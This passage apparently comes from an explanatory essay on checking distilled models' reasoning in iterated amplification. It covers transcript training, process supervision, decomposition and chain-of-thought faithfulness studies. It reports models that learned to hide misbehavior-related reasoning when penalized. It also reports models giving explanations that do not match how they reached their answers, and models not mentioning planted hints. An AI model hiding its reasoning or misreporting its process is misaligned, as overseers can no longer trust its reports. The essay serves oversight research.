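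Other proofs cover whole ranges of inputs at once. In 2017 a tool called Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Later tools have worked on image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they have mostly proved narrow properties, such as that a small change to the pixels will not change the label.

Christiano hoped that developers could verify the fast copy against a slow, trusted model in every round. They would use a trusted model of H to build a trusted model of the first amplified system. A copy that passed the check against that model would then help to build the next amplified system. The first round could cover a small range of questions, where a proof might be feasible, but later rounds would need proofs about language models with billions of parameters.

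## Can the slow steps be kept instead of discarded?

These tests all try to recover what distillation discarded. A developer could instead train the copy on the whole transcript, so that it writes out its subquestions and subanswers before it answers. For σ¹³(1), it would write that σ⁶(1) = 2, σ⁶(2) = 1 and σ(1) = 5, and then answer 5. A person could check those three steps without looking inside the network.

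### Training on the transcript

Training on the transcript replaces X's loss, −log p_θ(A | Q), with

−Σᵢ [log p_θ(Qᵢ | Q, …, Aᵢ₋₁) + log p_θ(Aᵢ | Q, …, Qᵢ)] − log p_θ(A | Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ).

The subquestions and subanswers now have terms of their own, so the copy has to learn to write them.

One transcript covers only one level of the tree, so it gives each subanswer without the reasoning behind it. A checker who doubts a subanswer can ask the copy that subquestion separately and read another transcript. If each question splits into five for ten levels, following one branch to the bottom takes 11 questions, compared with 12.2 million for the whole tree. But the checker has to pick the right branch. If the only mistake is in one answer at the bottom, a random branch has about a one in ten million chance of reaching it.

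Written steps also take time to produce. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time they take on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length and then writes a condensed answer. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 29.0% before training.

| Student's training data | Instruction at test time | Average tokens | Accuracy |
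|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed answers only | Answer directly | 321 | 34.0% |
| Full reasoning | Think first | 8,741 | 37.6% |
| Full reasoning for hard questions, condensed answers for the rest | Answer directly | 799 | 34.5% |
| Full reasoning for hard questions, condensed answers for the rest | Think first | 7,562 | 38.9% |

Training on the reasoning added 3.6 points over training on condensed answers alone, and made the responses 27 times as long. The condensed answers, which could include a short explanation, accounted for more than half of the improvement over the original model. The student trained only on full reasoning still wrote 5,134 tokens on average when told to answer directly. The student trained on both could reason at length or answer briefly, although its small lead in accuracy may be due to chance.

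Long reasoning can also be too hard for a small student to learn. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on either long or short solutions to the same 7,500 math problems. Averaged over five benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 27.0 after training on long solutions and 34.2 after training on short ones. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 73.0 with long solutions and 59.3 with short ones. In both model families, students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and those with 7 billion or more did better with long ones.

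The long and short solutions came from different teachers, so length may not be the whole explanation. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student did best when trained on a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones. It scored 45.9 with this mixture, compared with 40.3 with long solutions alone and 43.4 with short ones alone. Training changed the probabilities of words like "wait" and "but" the most, which suggests that students pick up a good deal of the teacher's style along with its reasoning.

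Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained students on data closer to H's transcripts. They split each question about a passage into two steps, identifying the type of question and finding the relevant fact. They trained some students on correct steps and others on deliberately wrong ones, but every training example had the right final answer.

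| Question set and student | Answers only | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

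MARCO was the only dataset where training on correct steps beat training on answers alone, and training on wrong steps often did little harm. One question was where a man had worked while he was also at Haigazian University. A student trained on wrong steps wrote down a fact about the Royal Air Force College and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". These questions need only two steps, which the students could probably manage without writing anything, so the written steps may have made little difference.

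The clearest steps were not the most useful for training either. In one study, 100 participants rated the two-step explanations far easier to follow than DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. But on the same questions, R1's reasoning produced the most accurate student models in every case except Qwen3 8B. Good training text also need not record the teacher's own reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) describes methods that write new reasoning to fit a teacher's answer, and reports that training on this text can work better than training on the original reasoning in some settings.

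A developer could also keep only part of the reasoning. Kalwar and colleagues used partial masking to train students that write a shorter chain of thought, and preliminary checks suggest that these students do the missing part internally. If so, a reader can check the reasoning only from the middle onward.

### Rewarding correct steps

Training can also reward the copy for each correct step, a method called process supervision. The copy need not be any slower than one trained to imitate written reasoning, but someone has to judge the steps during training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 mainly reward correct final answers, so they did not directly reward those models for writing valid steps.

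In iterated amplification, H is a natural judge of the steps. H may not know the best transit design, but can tell whether a subquestion is relevant and whether a conclusion follows from the subanswers. But the reward depends on what the copy writes, so a copy that finds σ¹³(1) by the cycle method can still earn full marks by writing H's three lines first.

Penalizing a model for bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI research in which models penalized for reasoning about misbehavior learned to hide their intent and kept misbehaving. Rewarding correct arithmetic is safer because a judge can check the written step against the right result, but can't check a motive the model never mentions.

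### Running the decomposition for every question

The third option is to skip distillation for the top levels of the tree and give each subquestion to a separate model call. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared this with two ways of reasoning in a single call, using an early Claude model and 1,200 questions. With separate calls, the model listed subquestions, answered each without seeing the original question, and then used the subanswers to choose a final answer.

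They tested whether the final answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake into it, or adding something to the prompt that favored a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. A higher truncation score in the table means the final answer depended on more of the reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Truncation score | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy change with a biased prompt |
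|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one call | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate calls | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions accounts for most of the increase in the fourth column. Only separate calls protected against bias, because the user's suggestion can't affect a call whose prompt doesn't include it. The final call's prompt does include the original question, so its answer can still fail to reflect the subanswers. Using separate calls was 4.2 points less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought, and only 2.1 points more accurate than answering with worked examples and no reasoning.

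Later work took separate calls much further. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment described earlier, Meyerson and colleagues used at least three calls for each of more than a million moves. Their formula for the expected cost shows why they made the steps so small. With s moves in total, m moves per call, a probability p of getting each move right, a required lead of k votes and a cost c per move,

cost ≈ c·s·k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1)).

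The lead k has to grow only with the logarithm of s, so the method scales well when each call makes one move. When each call makes many moves, two calls are unlikely to give matching answers, because every move has to be the same. If p is 99%, using 1,000 moves per call would make the whole task more than 10,000 times as expensive as using one.

The puzzle was unusually well suited to this method. The researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt, and each call needed only the previous move and the positions of the disks. A planner's knowledge of a city is much harder to pass on. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that every handoff adds communication overhead and can lose information, and cites tests on the PlanCraft planning task in which splitting the work among agents reduced performance by 39% to 70%. Separate calls therefore suit problems whose state fits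 into a short message.

### Steps that do not produce the answer

The transcript loss doesn't ensure that the copy uses the steps it writes, and more training data can't fix this. Its last term, −log p_θ(A | Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ), rewards the copy for giving the right answer after the steps, but the copy can still see the question. It can learn to write H's steps, find the answer in some other way, and reach the same loss as a copy that uses what it wrote.

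A chain of thought is *faithful* if it correctly describes what caused the model to give its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this into four requirements:

- *Causal relevance*: changing a step would change the conclusion.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- *Completeness*: the reasoning leaves out no important cause.
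- *Soundness*: the steps follow proper standards, such as those of logic. The researchers apply this one less strictly, since a model can faithfully report bad reasoning.

If a copy's chain of thought is faithful and has the same steps as the slow procedure, the copy has procedural fidelity, at least at the level of detail it writes down.

The basic test repeats the previous section's swap in text. We change the first line of the copy's working from σ⁶(1) = 2 to σ⁶(1) = 8 and let the copy continue. A copy that uses its steps will answer 4, as H would. If it still answers 5, it may not be using its steps, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues add that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer can also be misleading.

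In other tests, researchers plant a cause, such as a suggested answer in the prompt, and check whether the model mentions it. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another study found that R1 mentioned such hints 59% of the time, so the rate depends heavily on the test. Some critics think these tests exaggerate the problem.

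The method Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 is partly visible. It combined a rough sum of numbers near those two with more exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, however, it described carrying digits, as a textbook would. A copy trained on H's transcripts could similarly give H's explanation for an answer it found another way.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues tried to turn such tests into routine measurements. Let p be the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, and p′ the probability of the same answer with the reasoning removed. They define

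necessity = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′).

A score near 0 means the reasoning made little difference. There are two similar scores: one uses a paraphrase of the reasoning, which should not change the answer, and the other uses reasoning about an unrelated problem, which should not support the answer.

The researchers trained versions of Olmo 3 7B to have one of three faults: justifying an answer they already had, writing in code, or writing about an unrelated problem while working out the answer internally. Each fault shifted the score designed to detect it. But the result for the first fault was almost guaranteed, because the model still had the correct answer in its prompt when its reasoning was removed. The researchers also introduced the faults deliberately and assumed the original model was healthy.

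The necessity score is hard to interpret when the model is confident. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. A drop from 99% to 90% still gives 0.83, although the model hardly needed its reasoning. Developers should look at the two probabilities as well as the score.

Even necessary steps may not mean what they appear to mean. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A second program computes the same sequence but adds 10 to each number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one back. Its notes are necessary, because deleting them would ruin the calculation, but a reader who took them literally would get every number wrong.

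Puduppully and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems of up to 15 operations, in which a program can check every step. One model trained on solutions in which the tokens in the first 30% of the sentences were scrambled, and it learned to write similarly scrambled text. It solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no steps. The scrambled text evidently helped, though no person could have checked it.

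The models trained on clean solutions are more relevant to iterated amplification, where each round brings harder questions. The share of their correct answers that came with invalid steps rose from 0.5% on 15-operation problems to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations had no error in form or arithmetic, and the checker caught them only by comparing each step with the problem.

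Those figures somewhat overstate the danger. The checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if it has the same value as the right one. Always answering 0 would also score about 15%, so some correct answers were probably luck. But nobody had trained these models to hide anything, and every solution they learned from was valid. A developer who found the written steps reliable on training questions could not assume they would be reliable in the next round.

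### Which tasks can afford the steps?

Barez and colleagues also describe a more hopeful view, that a model must use its written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them. Long, inherently serial problems are the clearest case. This seems compatible with the results on longer word problems: the model depends more on its steps as problems get harder, but also makes more mistakes in them. This reliance on written steps protects less as models learn to do more in a single pass, and the UK institute's tests suggest that they are learning to.

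Written steps are most useful when they are much easier to check than the answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives proofs, programs and structured plans as examples of work whose parts can be tested for consistency with one another. The steps of a proof don't even have to be faithful to how the model found the result, because the result is true if every line follows from the ones before. Checking the transit planner's steps can't guarantee that the decision is right, but a city makes such a decision rarely and lives with it for decades, which justifies a few thousand extra tokens and a day of a person's time.

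Discarding the steps makes more sense when an answer is easy to check by itself, when a mistake would do little harm, or when someone has proved a faster method correct. For example, readers don't need to see 63 lookups if the model can use the cycle method.

A single model can answer either quickly or slowly. If the mixed student from *NaturalThoughts* thought first on 5% of questions and answered the rest directly, it would use an average of about 1,140 tokens per question, 42% more than answering every question directly. However, the reasoning a model writes in one mode doesn't show how it reaches its answers in the other.

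The security engineer's log files are the hardest case. A network can produce far more lines than it is practical to analyze step by step, and one missed attack may do serious damage. The engineer could ask for written reasoning only when the fast copy flags a line as suspicious. That would help filter out false alarms, but if the copy wrongly passed an attack as harmless, there would be no transcript to check.
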